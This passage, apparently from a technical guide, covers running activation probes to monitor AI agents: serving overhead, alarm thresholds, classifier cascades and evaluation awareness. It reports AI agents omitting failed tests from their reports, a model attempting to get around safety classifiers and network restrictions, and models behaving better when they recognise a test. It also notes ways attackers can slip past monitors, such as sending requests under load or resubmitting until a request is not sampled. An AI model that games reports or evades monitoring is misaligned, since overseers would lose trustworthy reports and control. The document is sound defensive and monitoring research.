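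Larger probes are fast too. In *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations*, Salehmohamed, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) timed five probes, some of them small transformers, on answers from LLaMA-2-7B. The probes took 0.15 to 6.66 milliseconds per answer, out of about 4.33 seconds to generate and probe it. The probe times exclude delivering the activations, which came to about 25 megabytes for a 96-token answer.

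### Why reading activations can slow a model down

A GPU runs a model as a long series of small programs called kernels, and launching each one separately from the CPU takes time. *CoRun* (2026) describes the usual remedy, a CUDA graph, which is a recording of the whole series that the GPU can replay after a single launch. This helps most during decoding, when the model generates one token at a time for each request and the kernels are short. *Foundry* (2026) reports that turning CUDA graphs off noticeably slows decoding. During prefill, the model's first pass over the prompt, serving software commonly launches kernels one by one because prompt lengths vary too much to record a graph for each.

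Replay works only if the operations and memory addresses stay the same. Researchers usually read activations with a hook, a piece of Python code that runs whenever the model reaches a chosen layer. The GPU can't replay Python code. *OrigaMI* (2026) reports that two popular research tools, NNsight and TransformerLens, break the CUDA graph in this way, so the CPU has to go back to launching every kernel itself.

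Yu and colleagues measured this effect with DMI-Lib, their software for reading internals during serving. DMI-Lib includes the copying in the recorded graph. Each activation is copied to a reserved area of GPU memory, and a separate CPU thread collects it while the model keeps running. With a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, and 64 requests at once, this method made a decoding step 5% slower. Using Python callbacks instead of the reserved area made the step 64% slower, almost entirely because the model's own computation slowed down.

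Batching complicates monitoring. A server processes many users' requests together, and requests join and leave the batch all the time, so the monitor has to assign each score to the right request and keep a running result until that request ends.

The monitor's probe weights and saved activations also take up memory that the server could use for its KV cache, which stores the intermediate results that self-attention needs from earlier tokens. The size of this cache limits how many requests the server can handle at once and how long they can be.

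### How much data the activations contain

Some monitors send activations from the GPU to the host, the computer it is attached to. For Gemma-2-9B, which has 42 layers and stores each number in two bytes, the volume per token is

3,584 × 2 × 42 = 301,056 bytes

or about 301 KB. A server that processes 10,000 tokens a second would produce 3 GB of activations a second, or 260 terabytes a day. The link between GPU and host has a fixed capacity. If activations arrive faster than the link can carry them, they pile up in GPU memory until the model has to wait or the monitor discards some.

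Scoring on the GPU avoids most of this traffic, because only the scores have to leave:

| What leaves the GPU | Per token | At 10,000 tokens a second |
|---|---|---|
| Activations from all 42 layers | 301,056 bytes | 3 GB a second |
| Activations from one layer | 7,168 bytes | 72 MB a second |
| Scores from 1,000 probes | 4,000 bytes | 40 MB a second |
| Score from one probe | 4 bytes | 40 KB a second |

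The coding agent's model is larger, and the activations from its 50 layers fill 40 GB per session. A million sessions a day would produce 40 petabytes. A four-byte score for each of the ten million daily model calls would take up only 40 MB.

A company that stores only probe scores cannot test a new probe on past activations. If it also stores the tokens, it can recompute the activations by running the tokens through the model again. At four bytes per token, a session of 50,000 tokens takes 200 KB, and a day with a million such sessions takes 200 GB.

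### Exporting activations with DMI-Lib and vLLM Hook

DMI-Lib is for users who want the activations themselves. Yu and colleagues tested it on an H100 GPU with three open models of 4 to 14 billion parameters, using 500 requests from each of two chat collections. Exporting one activation per layer, plus the model's final outputs, slowed the runs by 1.0–3.3%. With seven reading points per layer, the slowdown was 0.4–6.8%, compared with 34–60% for ordinary PyTorch hooks and 54–71% for NNsight.

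They also simulated live traffic on vLLM, a widely used open-source serving system, and exported every layer's activations. The average overhead was about 6% under moderate load. At up to 16 requests a second, the typical time per generated token rose by less than 10%. In a separate test on the 14-billion-parameter model, the reserved memory reduced the largest batch that fitted on the GPU from 124 requests to 116.

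These figures hold only while the link can keep up. Yu and colleagues deliberately overloaded it by running prefill alone, which produces activations fastest, and reading 325 points in the model, including its large tables of attention weights. The run took roughly seven to eight times as long as normal. DMI-Lib can skip some requests when overloaded, which in one test cut the slowdown from 692% to 56%. One of its built-in rules skips the newest requests first. That suits research, but an attacker could evade a safety monitor that used this rule by sending requests when the server is busy.

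The same study found that vLLM Hook, an IBM plug-in for reading and steering models on vLLM, was unusable in live serving. Even at one request a second, users waited 10 to 15 times as long for the first token. That result applies to the plug-in's first version and is now out of date. In *vLLM Hook v1*, Ko, Fang and colleagues (2026) describe a November 2026 rewrite that keeps the CUDA graphs by default. They call the remaining decoding overhead small but give no figure, and they advise developers to read as few internal states as possible.

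### Scoring on the GPU with SingProbe

Ant Group's *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) describes a probe that runs inside the serving software and sends out only scores. It reads one layer from each of the shallow, middle and deep parts of the model and passes them through a small attention block. At every token it scores the user's intent, the safety of the answer and the risk that the answer is made up.

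Ant Group measured the delay a probe adds to its own model, Ling-3.0-flash, with prompts of 8,192 tokens, answers of 1,024 tokens and between 1 and 32 requests at once. It ran each setting eight times with and without the probe. When the probe read only the answer, the time between tokens rose by 0.18–0.45%. When it also read the prompt, the wait for the first token rose by 0.9–2.3% on average, though at two and four simultaneous requests the results varied too much between runs to be reliable. The report's claim of less than 0.5% overhead therefore applies to the time between tokens, not the wait for the first one. Ant Group also compared medians, which are a poor guide to delays in the slowest requests.

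### A thousand probes at once with GateWatch

An operator may want separate probes for many kinds of harm. Spanioli and David (2026), in *GATEWATCH*, ran 1,000 probes at once on Gemma-2-9B with vLLM and one A100 GPU. Their own probes are short logical rules over SAE features, such as "flag the request if feature A was active anywhere and feature B was not active at the last token". A rule uses about four features on average, so the server calculates only those features.

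A full SAE with 16,384 features needs about 59 million multiplications per token at one layer of Gemma-2-9B. Running one at each of the 42 layers would take about 2.5 billion, more than a quarter of what the model itself needs. Spanioli and David could not fit full SAEs into memory when they tried to read every layer and every token. They tested a reduced version that calculated only the features its probes needed.

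They also compared two ways to run linear probes. The buffered version stores the activations from all layers and scores them at the end. With up to 8,192 tokens in one step, that means storing about 2.5 GB, and the storage alone cost 7.2% of throughput (the number of tokens the server generates per second). The streamed version uses the fact that a linear score is a sum over layers:

score = b + w₁ · h₁ + w₂ · h₂ + … + w₄₂ · h₄₂

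The server can add each layer's term to a probe's score as soon as that layer has run, then discard the activation. Averaging over tokens works the same way, because the average of the scores equals the score of the average activation. For 1,000 probes, the server keeps 1,000 running totals per request, which take 3.9 KiB. The buffered version kept an average activation for every layer, which took 588 KiB.

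The table shows how much performance the server lost with 1,000 probes of each kind. The last column gives the increase in time per token for the slowest 1% of cases, at eight requests a second.

| Probes | Throughput lost: one layer, last token | Throughput lost: all layers, last token | Throughput lost: all layers and tokens | KV-cache capacity lost: all layers and tokens | Slowest tokens: all layers and tokens |
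|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, buffered | 1.5% | 7.7% | 14.9% | 23.5% | not tested |
| Linear, streamed | 1.9% | 4.8% | 4.2% | 0.7% | +8.4% |
| Small neural networks | 3.2% | 15.1% | 18.7% | 31.5% | +23.7% |
| SAE, needed features only | 4.2% | 15.2% | 33.9% | 27.8% | +95.5% |
| GateWatch | 2.4% | 2.5% | 2.9% | 0.2% | +5.5% |

Every kind of probe added little overhead when it read one layer at one token. The large overheads came from reading every layer and token with probes that have large weights or must store whole activations. A neural network probe cannot avoid this storage by keeping a running total of its outputs, because its output for an average activation differs from the average of its outputs.

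GateWatch takes little compute to run, but ordinary linear probes that read one layer at the last token take even less and were more accurate in tests. Across 24 text-classification tasks, the linear probes were right 83.8% of the time, compared with 80.5% for GateWatch's most accurate small rules. GateWatch's main advantage is that people can read its rules, if the SAE features have accurate labels.

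The test also measured cost more thoroughly than usefulness. Only 48 of the 1,000 GateWatch probes were real; the rest were synthetic copies with different features. The rival probes had random weights at every layer except one. Random weights take as long to multiply as trained ones, so the timings are still informative. But nobody has shown that 1,000 such probes would detect anything on live traffic.

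In all these comparisons, the people who built each system also set up the alternatives it was tested against. Spanioli and David programmed the competing probes in their own plug-in, and Yu and colleagues configured the tools that DMI-Lib outperformed. The percentages also cannot be used to rank the three systems against each other, because DMI-Lib exports activations, SingProbe runs a single probe on three layers, and GateWatch runs a thousand rules, all on different models.

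### How to choose what to read and when

The company behind the coding agent should start with the harm it wants to prevent. It has to stop a password search before the tool call runs, so the probe must score live activations on the GPU. The agent can keep writing while the score builds up, but the program that executes its commands waits for the final score. The company also has to decide what to do when a score is missing, such as when the monitor crashes. Holding back the command is safer, but customers will notice the delay. If the company only wants to count how often the agent leaves failed tests out of its reports, it can log the tokens and replay them overnight, which adds no delay.

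The next choice is whether the probe reads the prompt, the output or both. A probe that reads the prompt can give a score before the model writes anything. One example supplied with vLLM Hook uses the prompt's last token to estimate whether an agent's next action will follow instructions hidden in a tool's output. To catch a harmful command that the agent decides on by itself, the probe should also read the output as the agent writes it. This adds little work when answers are much shorter than prompts, as they were in Ant Group's test.

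Monitoring agents takes extra care because each prompt repeats the agent's earlier steps. Many servers reuse stored results for the text they have already processed, which is called prefix caching, and compute no new activations for it. The monitor then receives activations only for the new tokens, so it has to carry over its running score from the previous call. Spanioli and David switched prefix caching off in their throughput tests, so their results don't cover this case.

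The company should start by probing one layer, and add others only if they improve detection on examples the probe was not trained on. In Ant Group's tests, going from one layer to three raised the AUROC for unsafe answers only from 0.965 to 0.968. For made-up answers, it rose from 0.775 to 0.796 with three layers and to 0.799 with eight. If several layers help, streaming the scores avoids storing the activations.

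A probe that needs little compute can run on every request. Sampling would save little, and a random 1% sample would miss about 99% of the harmful tasks. Sampling is better suited to tools that need more compute. The company could replay 1% of its sessions each night and run SAEs on them without slowing any customer's request. This would add roughly 1% to the model's own computation, plus the compute for the SAEs. The company should choose these sessions at random, because if it analyses only those the server had time to record, busy periods will be underrepresented and the measured rates may be wrong.

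Finally, the company should test the monitor on its own hardware by running the same traffic with and without the probe, at the highest load it expects. It should record throughput, the wait for the first token, the delay for the slowest 1% of tokens and the largest number of simultaneous requests. If the probe reduces throughput by a share x, the company needs 1/(1 − x) times as many GPUs to serve the same traffic. For a company with 1,000 GPUs, a 3% loss means buying about 31 more, and a 34% loss means buying about 515.

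## How to set alarm thresholds and handle alarms

The company behind the coding agent has to choose a threshold for its probe, work out how many alarms to expect each day, and decide what happens to the agent's work when one goes off.

### Why a high AUROC does not make a usable alarm

The AUROC summarises a monitor's performance over every possible threshold, but an operator uses only one, usually one that keeps false alarms rare. Suppose 8% of harmless cases score higher than every harmful case, and the other 92% score lower than every harmful case. A random harmful case scores higher than a random harmless one 92% of the time, so the AUROC is 0.92. But any threshold that flags only 5% of harmless cases is above every harmful case's score, so the monitor detects none of the harmful cases.

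In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) found a similar gap in tests of real monitors. Gao chose thresholds on one set of cases, aiming for a false-positive rate of at most 5% or 10%, and then applied them unchanged to new cases. In one of the four settings, the monitor looked for high-stakes conversations, using data from McKenzie and colleagues. In another, it predicted whether a small Llama model would refuse a request. The other two settings used agent benchmarks. On AgentDojo, the monitor predicted whether an agent would carry out an attacker's instructions hidden in a tool's output. On ST-WebAgentBench, it predicted whether an agent operating customer-management software in a browser would fail its task.

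| What the monitor predicts | AUROC | False alarms, 5% setting | Detected, 5% setting | False alarms, 10% setting | Detected, 10% setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes conversation | 0.957 | 0.7% | 64.2% | 2.3% | 74.2% |
| Refusal | 0.935 | 2.4% | 71.9% | 9.1% | 78.2% |
| Hijacked agent (last token) | 0.803 | 0% | 5.3% | 18.7% | 52.6% |
| Hijacked agent (average of all tokens) | 0.922 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 10.5% |
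| Failing web agent | 0.874 | no threshold | no threshold | no threshold | no threshold |

The monitors in the top two rows combine activations with features of the text, and the others use activations alone.

In AgentDojo, the agent attempted each case ten times. The monitor that averaged over all tokens ranked individual attempts well, with an AUROC of 0.922, but at its 5% setting it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed the attacker at least once. The version that read only the last token caught two of them at the 5% setting and 20 at the 10% setting, but at 10% it also raised false alarms in 14 of 75 cases (18.7%). If the new cases had resembled the ones used to set the threshold, the chance of so many false alarms would have been about 0.2%.

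Adding activations to the text features still helped in some cases. At the 5% setting, it raised detection from 37.8% to 64.2% for high-stakes conversations and from 61.3% to 71.9% for refusals. It brought no such gain in AgentDojo.

The agent tests were also small. Gao had set a minimum of 40 harmful cases beforehand, but AgentDojo produced only 38, so Gao labels that result as insufficiently supported. By the 3/n rule, catching none of 38 is compatible with a true detection rate of up to about 8%. The outcome also depends on treating ten attempts as one case. When Gao reanalysed the attempts one at a time, only four of the ten runs had enough data to set a 5% threshold. Both agent tests used a single layer of one model with seven billion parameters. They show that a monitor can have a good AUROC and still be useless as an alarm, but not how often this happens in deployed systems.

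A change that improves the alarm can lower the AUROC. Gao retrained the refusal monitor with an emphasis on the range with few false alarms. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but detection at the 10% setting rose from 77.8% to 81.1%, with fewer false alarms. This was an exploratory test on data Gao had already seen, and a version tuned for the 5% setting did worse than the original. In 2025 work on classifiers that need little compute, Cunningham and colleagues replaced the ordinary AUROC with one that covers only false-positive rates from 0.1% to 10%, on a logarithmic scale, because they considered the ordinary AUROC unreliable in that range. For a particular deployment, the most useful figure is the detection rate at the false-positive rate the operator can accept.

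### How false alarms add up over a task

An agent's monitor usually checks every model call, so a harmless task gives it several chances to raise a false alarm. If it wrongly flags a single call with probability p, it passes that call with probability 1 − p. If the calls are independent, it passes all n calls with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one false alarm in the task is therefore

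1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Calls per task | Tasks with a false alarm, at 5% per call | Tasks with a false alarm, at 0.1% per call |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 22.6% | 0.5% |
| 10 | 40.1% | 1.0% |
| 20 | 64.2% | 2.0% |
| 100 | 99.4% | 9.5% |

Suppose the coding agent's probe wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless calls and detects 80% of harmful tasks. With ten calls per task, it raises a false alarm in 1 − 0.999¹⁰, or 0.9955%, of the 999,990 harmless tasks. That makes about 9,955 false alarms and eight true ones a day, so about one alarm in 1,245 is real.

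In practice, the calls within a task are not independent, because each prompt repeats the agent's earlier steps. Gao points out that the false-alarm rate per task can therefore be anywhere from p to np. For the coding agent, that means about 1,000 to 10,000 false alarms a day. If the same harmless file sets off the probe in all ten calls, the company gets ten flags but has only one task to review.

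If the company sets the threshold per task, it doesn't have to guess how the calls are related. It takes the highest score from each harmless task and chooses a threshold that few of these scores exceed. The same method works for a probe that scores every token, which can raise a false alarm at any of the thousands of tokens in a long answer.

### How many harmless cases a threshold needs

To set a threshold, engineers need scores from harmless tasks that they did not use to train the probe. The simplest rule is to collect m such tasks and use their highest score as the threshold. The threshold is too low if more than a share α of all future harmless tasks would exceed it. That can happen only if none of the m tasks came from the highest-scoring share α. Each task avoids that group with probability 1 − α, so all m avoid it with probability (1 − α)ᵐ. To keep this risk at or below δ, the engineers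 need

(1 − α)ᵐ ≤ δ

Taking logarithms, as for the 3/n rule, and dividing by log(1 − α), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives

m ≥ log δ / log(1 − α)

For 95% confidence, δ is 0.05:

| Highest acceptable false-positive rate | Harmless tasks needed | False alarms a day in a million tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 100,000 |
| 5% | 59 | 50,000 |
| 1% | 299 | 10,000 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 1,000 |
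| 0.01% | 29,956 | 100 |

Cases have to be independent, and calls within the same task are not, so 3,000 calls from 300 independent tasks count as 300 cases. Gao's web-agent test had only 23 independent harmless cases, too few even for a 10% limit on false alarms. The monitor therefore had no valid threshold and never raised an alarm, so Gao does not count the absence of false alarms as a success.

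A sample that barely meets the minimum size gives a very strict threshold, so the monitor catches fewer harmful cases. With 69 harmless conversations, Gao had to set the threshold at the highest score to guarantee the 5% limit on false alarms, and the combined monitor then flagged only 0.7% of harmless test cases. With 372 harmless requests in the refusal test, the twelfth-highest score was enough. But a larger sample can't help if harmful and harmless cases get similar scores.

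The coding agent's company can collect 2,995 tasks from a few minutes of traffic. There is a 3% chance that at least one of them is harmful. If one is, it might have the highest score in the sample, and a threshold set above that score would make the probe miss similar tasks. Someone should therefore read the highest-scoring tasks before the company sets the threshold.

The guarantee applies only while new tasks resemble the sample. On AgentDojo, a threshold that should have kept the false-alarm rate below 10% produced a rate of 18.7%. So the company should keep counting false alarms after launch and recalibrate when its customers' tasks change or a model update shifts the scores.

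Some customers may receive false alarms far more often than average. At the 5% setting in AgentDojo, the text-based monitor that Gao used for comparison wrongly flagged 2.7% of cases overall but 14.3% of those involving Slack. Suppose 2% of the coding agent's tasks are legitimate work on login systems, and these produce 90% of the 9,955 false alarms. The probe would then flag about 45% of those tasks, and the affected customers would probably stop using the product.

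The company can't calculate the detection rate from its alarms, because it doesn't know which harmful tasks it missed. It has to construct harmful tasks and count how many trigger an alarm. With 40 of these tasks, a measured rate of 80% has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points.

### Send flagged cases to a second check

Nobody can review 9,955 false alarms a day carefully. The usual solution is a cascade, in which a slower and more accurate check, often a language model that reads the whole exchange, examines only what the probe flags. Suppose this second check upholds 1% of the coding agent's false alarms and 90% of its true ones, and a person needs ten minutes to review each remaining alarm:

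| | False alarms a day | True alarms a day | Review time a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe alone | 9,955 | 8 | 1,660 hours |
| Probe and second check | 100 | 7 | 18 hours |

Three reviewers could handle the remaining alarms, and about one in 15 would be real. But the detection rate would fall from 80% to 72%.

Engineers should measure the second check on tasks that the probe has already flagged. A check that clears 99% of ordinary harmless tasks may clear far fewer of the harmless tasks that the probe wrongly flagged. The two checks work better together if they make different mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues found that, on attempts to get help with weapons, a probe's scores agreed less with a text classifier's than two text classifiers' scores agreed with each other. Combining the probe with a text classifier stopped more attacks than either did alone.

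A cascade can have two thresholds, τ₁ and τ₂, as in the Gemini study by Kramár and colleagues:

- If the score is at or below τ₁, treat the request as harmless.
- If it is between τ₁ and τ₂, ask the language model.
- If it is at or above τ₂, treat the request as harmful.

To choose the thresholds, Kramár and colleagues imagine starting with every request going to the language model. They then use the probe alone to classify more and more requests, working inward from its lowest and highest scores, where its classifications are most certain. They always take the step that adds the least error per language model call avoided.

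With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the language model, the best cascade had a lower weighted error than either the probe or Flash alone, at about one fiftieth of Flash's cost. The evidence for the lower cost is stronger than the evidence for the lower error, because the error bars overlap for most settings. The paper gives the share of requests sent to Flash as 8% in one place and about 3% in another.

The best threshold depends on how much a missed attack matters compared with a false alarm. Kramár and colleagues normally counted one false alarm on an ordinary request as heavily as ten missed attacks. When they raised this to 50, their chosen probe design gave false alarms on 0.2% of short ordinary requests instead of 0.7%, but it missed 16.7% of short attacks instead of 8.6%, and 70% of attacks disguised as stories instead of 42%. Operators should agree on these weights before looking at the results.

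When harm is very rare, it is hard to justify an upper threshold above which the coding agent's company blocks tasks without a second check. Suppose the company wants at least half of the tasks it blocks this way to be harmful. If four of the ten harmful tasks each day score above the threshold, at most four of the 999,990 harmless ones can. Confirming such a low rate would take a test on about 750,000 harmless tasks, and skipping the second check for eight tasks a day would save almost nothing.

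Anthropic's 2025 pipeline had only the lower threshold. Cunningham and colleagues treated every prompt below it as harmless and sent the rest to a classifier built from their largest model. They calculated the cost as

total cost = cost of stage 1 + f · cost of stage 2

where f is the share of harmless prompts that stage 1 passes on. If the probe costs 0.1% as much as the large classifier and passes on 5% of harmless prompts, the pipeline costs 5.1% as much as running the classifier on everything. In their tests, a moving-average probe as the first stage cut the cost more than tenfold without a significant loss of performance. Some cascades even did slightly better than the large classifier alone, probably because the probe screened out harmless prompts that the classifier would have flagged.

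In the cascade, attackers can also bypass the stronger classifier if they can make the probe confident that a request is harmless. Kramár and colleagues warn against choosing at random which requests get the second check, because an attacker could resend the same request until it isn't chosen.

Anthropic tested its later system on real traffic and against attackers. In December 2025, Cunningham and colleagues ran it on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to a second-stage classifier, and the whole system flagged 0.05%, so the second stage cleared roughly 99 of every 100 exchanges it received. The probe's threshold could be loose because crossing it led only to another check, not to a refusal. For exchanges that reached the second stage, the final score combined both results, weighting the probe at 0.55 and the classifier at 0.45.

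Testers also spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the system, making about 198,000 attempts. They found one method that got more than five of eight dangerous questions answered in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. No method succeeded on all eight. Anthropic ran these tests on its own system. The tests covered only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so they don't show how well a cascade would detect a coding agent's password searches.

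### Match the response to the harm

An alarm can lead to anything from a refusal to a line in a log. The table compares four responses.

| Response | Harm done by a false alarm | Time available for checking |
|---|---|---|
| Block the action | Legitimate work fails or takes a detour | Until the action would run |
| Pause the session | The customer waits | Seconds for a second model, perhaps hours for a person |
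| Escalate to a reviewer while work continues | Reviewers lose time and may read private data | No fixed limit, but harm may happen first |
| Log the score | Almost none | No limit, because the log only helps with later cases |

A company can use the alarm counts to decide when to block. After the second check, the coding agent has about 14 false alarms for every true one. Blocking is therefore worthwhile if the harm it prevents is more than 14 times as bad as interrupting a legitimate task. Without the second check, the harm would have to be more than 1,200 times as bad.

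Claude Code combines several of these responses. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* explains that a classifier reviews each tool call before it runs and blocks risky ones. The agent then has to try another approach, and if it keeps attempting blocked actions, the system prompts the user. Because a false alarm often only makes the agent try something else, this system can tolerate more false alarms than one that ends the session.

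Asking the user every time would provide less protection than it seems to. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people who have to approve many actions stop reading them closely. A reviewer who sees one real alarm in 1,245 would probably stop reading closely too.

The classifier makes mistakes too. According to besthub.dev's *What Problem Does Claude Code's Auto Mode Actually Solve?*, it is itself a cascade, in which a fast filter that tends to block too much sends suspicious actions to a check that reasons at greater length. In Anthropic's tests, the whole pipeline wrongly flagged 0.4% of 10,000 real internal requests and missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data. It also missed 17% of 52 overeager actions, but with so small a sample, the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. If each of ten actions in a harmless task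 independently had a 0.4% chance of being wrongly flagged, about 4% of such tasks would be blocked at least once.

The right response also depends on whether anyone can undo the action. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* describes a 0-to-10 severity scale that the company used to grade flagged sessions. Overwriting a scratch file scores 0, deleting rows from a live database scores 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scores 10. An operator could use a similar scale to decide in advance which actions to log, which to hold for a second check and which to block.

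*Beyond the Black Box* (Tatsat and Shater, 2026) proposes using probes for part of this decision. One probe estimates whether the agent needs a tool, and another rates the next tool call as low, medium or high risk. If the rating is high, the system would block the call, ask for approval or run it in a sandbox. If the agent seems to need a tool but isn't about to call one, the system would pause the agent or send the case for review. This deployment design hasn't been tested as an alarm policy, so an operator who adopts it would still have to set the thresholds and count the false alarms.

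For the coding agent, a reasonable policy is to hold a flagged tool call while the second check runs. If the check takes five seconds, it delays about 1% of harmless tasks by that long, which few customers would notice. If the second check also flags the call, the system blocks it, tells the agent to continue without those passwords and puts the case in the reviewers' queue. On an average day this would wrongly block a call in about 100 harmless tasks. The company should also log scores below the threshold for each customer account. An attacker who retries a request ten times against a monitor that has an independent 80% chance of detecting each attempt has an 89% chance of getting through at least once, but will probably set off about eight alarms.

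## How inspection can change what it measures

Suppose the coding agent leaves 20% of failed tests out of its reports during the audit, but 30% once customers use it. The auditor's figure is accurate for the audit but too low for the product. This gap can arise because the model detects the audit and behaves differently, because steering disrupts the model, or because the auditor's copy runs with different settings from the live service. A monitor avoids most of these problems by reading the customer's own session. But reading can still alter the model's arithmetic slightly, and a monitor that blocks an action affects everything the agent does next.

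### Models that recognise a test

Anthropic calls evaluation awareness "verbalized" if the model mentions the test in its reasoning or reply, and "latent" if the model's activations show this awareness. After removing scenarios that openly mentioned evaluation or monitoring, Anthropic found signs of awareness in 7.6% of Claude Mythos Preview's test turns, and another 9.4% were ambiguous. In 465 ordinary Claude Code sessions, seven of about 2,700 turns (0.3%) had such a sign, and the model never mentioned a test. Anthropic cautions that false readings could be more common in real sessions with higher stakes.

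In one scenario, the model played a shopping assistant on a fictional darknet marketplace, and a user asked it to buy weapons-grade uranium. It refused and discussed nuclear proliferation as if the request were real. The activation verbalizer's descriptions included "safety evaluation context with escalating user manipulation". The transcript alone gives no reason to doubt that the model would refuse a real buyer too.

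A little algebra shows how far awareness could distort a measured rate. Let a be the share of test conversations in which the model recognises the test. It misbehaves at rate r₁ in those conversations and at rate r₀ in the others, so the auditor measures

m = a · r₁ + (1 − a) · r₀

Suppose a model misbehaves at an average rate m across its test conversations and shows awareness of being tested in a fraction a of them. Its rate of misbehavior in the rest is at most m/(1 − a), because the rate in the aware conversations cannot be below zero. In 28.7% of its test conversations, Mythos Preview showed some latent awareness of being tested but never mentioned it. Even if it had behaved perfectly in all of those, its rate of misbehavior in the rest would be at most 1/0.713, or about 1.4, times the measured average.

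That limit is less reassuring for some kinds of test. Awareness was especially common in scenarios that involved shutting the model down, giving it great autonomy in high-stakes situations, or letting it come across unethical or dangerous information. If a model recognised 90% of the shutdown tests, its rate of misbehaviour in the other 10% could be ten times the measured rate. Anthropic saw no obvious difference in alignment scores between these scenarios and others. The calculation also assumes that the verbalizer detects all awareness. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* argues that Anthropic underestimated awareness in that later model. It adds that the AI graders came largely from the same model family, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions.

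In the review *Claude Opus 4.6*, thezvi predicted that later Opus models would get better at recognising tests but mention them less. The prediction that they would mention tests less has not held up so far. Anthropic found that Opus 4.8 mentioned tests more often than its recent predecessors, according to thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.8*, although one automated measure showed the opposite. Anthropic also reports a significant increase for Claude Sonnet 5, whose activations appear to distinguish tests from real use in most cases.

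### What happens when developers suppress the awareness

Researchers can test whether a model's awareness of being evaluated changes its behaviour by suppressing the internal representation of that awareness and rerunning the same tests. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* included such an experiment in September 2025.

For Mythos Preview, Anthropic built three vectors from contrasting prompts:

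- an agent recognises a test, or does not;
- somebody is monitoring the outputs, or nobody is;
- an agent behaves differently when watched, or does not.

Suppressing any of the three vectors made the model mention tests less often, which suggests that the vectors had their intended effect. It also moderately increased misbehaviour. The largest increase was in helping users with misuse, with smaller increases in obeying harmful system prompts and deceiving users. The average deception score rose because graders gave slightly higher marks, not because the model told flagrant lies, and no transcript scored above 4 out of 10. Power-seeking and self-preservation changed little.

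Even with its awareness suppressed, Mythos Preview misbehaved less than Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did without steering. The control vectors, such as the one about trains, had modest or statistically insignificant effects. This experiment also used an early version of the model.

Other 2026 cards describe similar effects. thezvi quotes the Claude Opus 4.6 card as finding "modest increases" in some forms of misbehaviour, and Anthropic describes the behavioural effects of awareness in Sonnet 5 as modest so far. With the same three vectors, deception reportedly rose more in Claude Opus 4.7 than in earlier models, so an auditor can't assume the effect will stay small in the next model.

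The experiments also do not show exactly what the vectors removed. If they removed only the model's belief that it was being tested, the extra misbehaviour shows how much better the model behaves when it recognises a test. But a harmful request can itself make a model suspect a test, so the same vector may also represent some of the model's suspicion of the request. Suppressing it could then make the model less careful with real criminals too. Both explanations fit the increase in misuse, and comparison with control vectors about trains cannot distinguish them.

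A better control would be to apply the same suppression to real sessions in which the model shows no sign of believing it is being tested. Since there is no such belief to remove, its behaviour should stay the same. If the model helps with misuse more often in these sessions too, the vector has some effect other than removing that belief.

Developers can also look at behaviour outside tests. For Opus 4.8, Anthropic relied partly on internal trial use and on sandboxes that it believed the model could not tell from real use. thezvi doubts that this counts as mitigating the problem. During internal use of Claude Opus 5, Anthropic found attempts to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions, and rarer attempts to access a service illegitimately, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. This evidence needs no steering, but it covers only the situations that employees created and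 the misbehaviour that the monitoring caught.

### Steering beyond the model's normal range

Steering can put a model into a state that no real input would produce. Its behaviour in that state may be weak evidence of how it behaves in use.

Suppose the coding agent's activations have a typical length of 100. Let u be the awareness direction, scaled to length 1, so that h · u measures how far an activation h points that way. In customer sessions h · u averages 1, in tests it averages 6, and it almost never falls below −2 in either. An auditor who subtracts 10u moves an average test activation from 6 to −4. This is outside the normal range of h · u, although the activation's length has changed by only about 0.1%. To notice the problem, the auditor would have to compare h · u with its range in unsteered sessions.

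One remedy is to set h · u to its customer average, c, instead of subtracting a fixed amount:

h′ = h + (c − h · u) u

This gives h′ · u = c, a value the model often reaches. The activation as a whole may still be unnatural, because other parts of it can continue to represent the test. Steering at several layers makes this problem worse, because each layer adds to a running total, so the changes can accumulate.

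Steering with control vectors of the same length shows the damage that any push of that size would cause. The auditor should also give the steered agent ordinary coding tasks. If its success rate falls from 80% to 60%, it may be leaving out failed tests because it is confused. Fluent text doesn't rule this out, because a model can write normally while its reasoning suffers. Steering can also change other behaviour unexpectedly, as the "peaceful" and "relaxed" vectors did in Mythos Preview.

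### When the audited copy differs from the live service

The same weights can behave differently with another system prompt, the operator's standing instructions to the model. Claude.ai's system prompt contains safety instructions, and Anthropic found that Opus 5 handled harmful requests better with those instructions than through the API without a system prompt, in both single requests and longer conversations. For Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic largely dealt with some child-safety problems by updating the claude.ai prompt, and said it was working on a fix in training for future models. A company that uses the API without that prompt doesn't get its protection, so an audit of claude.ai would make the API look safer than it is.

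The coding agent's auditor should copy the live system prompt, tool descriptions, session length limits and number format. An auditor may run the model in fp32, which uses four bytes per number, while the live service uses bf16, which uses two. Just above 1, bf16 values are about 0.008 apart, so 1.003 rounds to 1. Auditors also tend to run fewer requests at once than a busy server does, and batch size can affect rounding.

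### Reading activations without changing the output

Copying an activation can change the model's result, even though it leaves the original untouched and gives the model no new input. Software often merges several calculations into one kernel and keeps the intermediate numbers in fp32 until the end. If a monitor reads one of these numbers, the kernel has to write it to memory. If the model's format is bf16, the number is rounded when it is written, and the next calculation starts from the rounded number.

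Yu and colleagues checked this for DMI-Lib on a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, served with vLLM. They compared the output with and without reading at various points:

| What the monitor reads | Output in bf16 | Output in fp32 |
|---|---|---|
| Token numbers | Identical | Identical |
| Queries and keys (which decide how much each earlier token counts) | Slightly different | Identical |
| Values (what self-attention takes from each token) and attention output | Identical | Identical |
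| Input, middle and output of the MLP | Identical | Identical |
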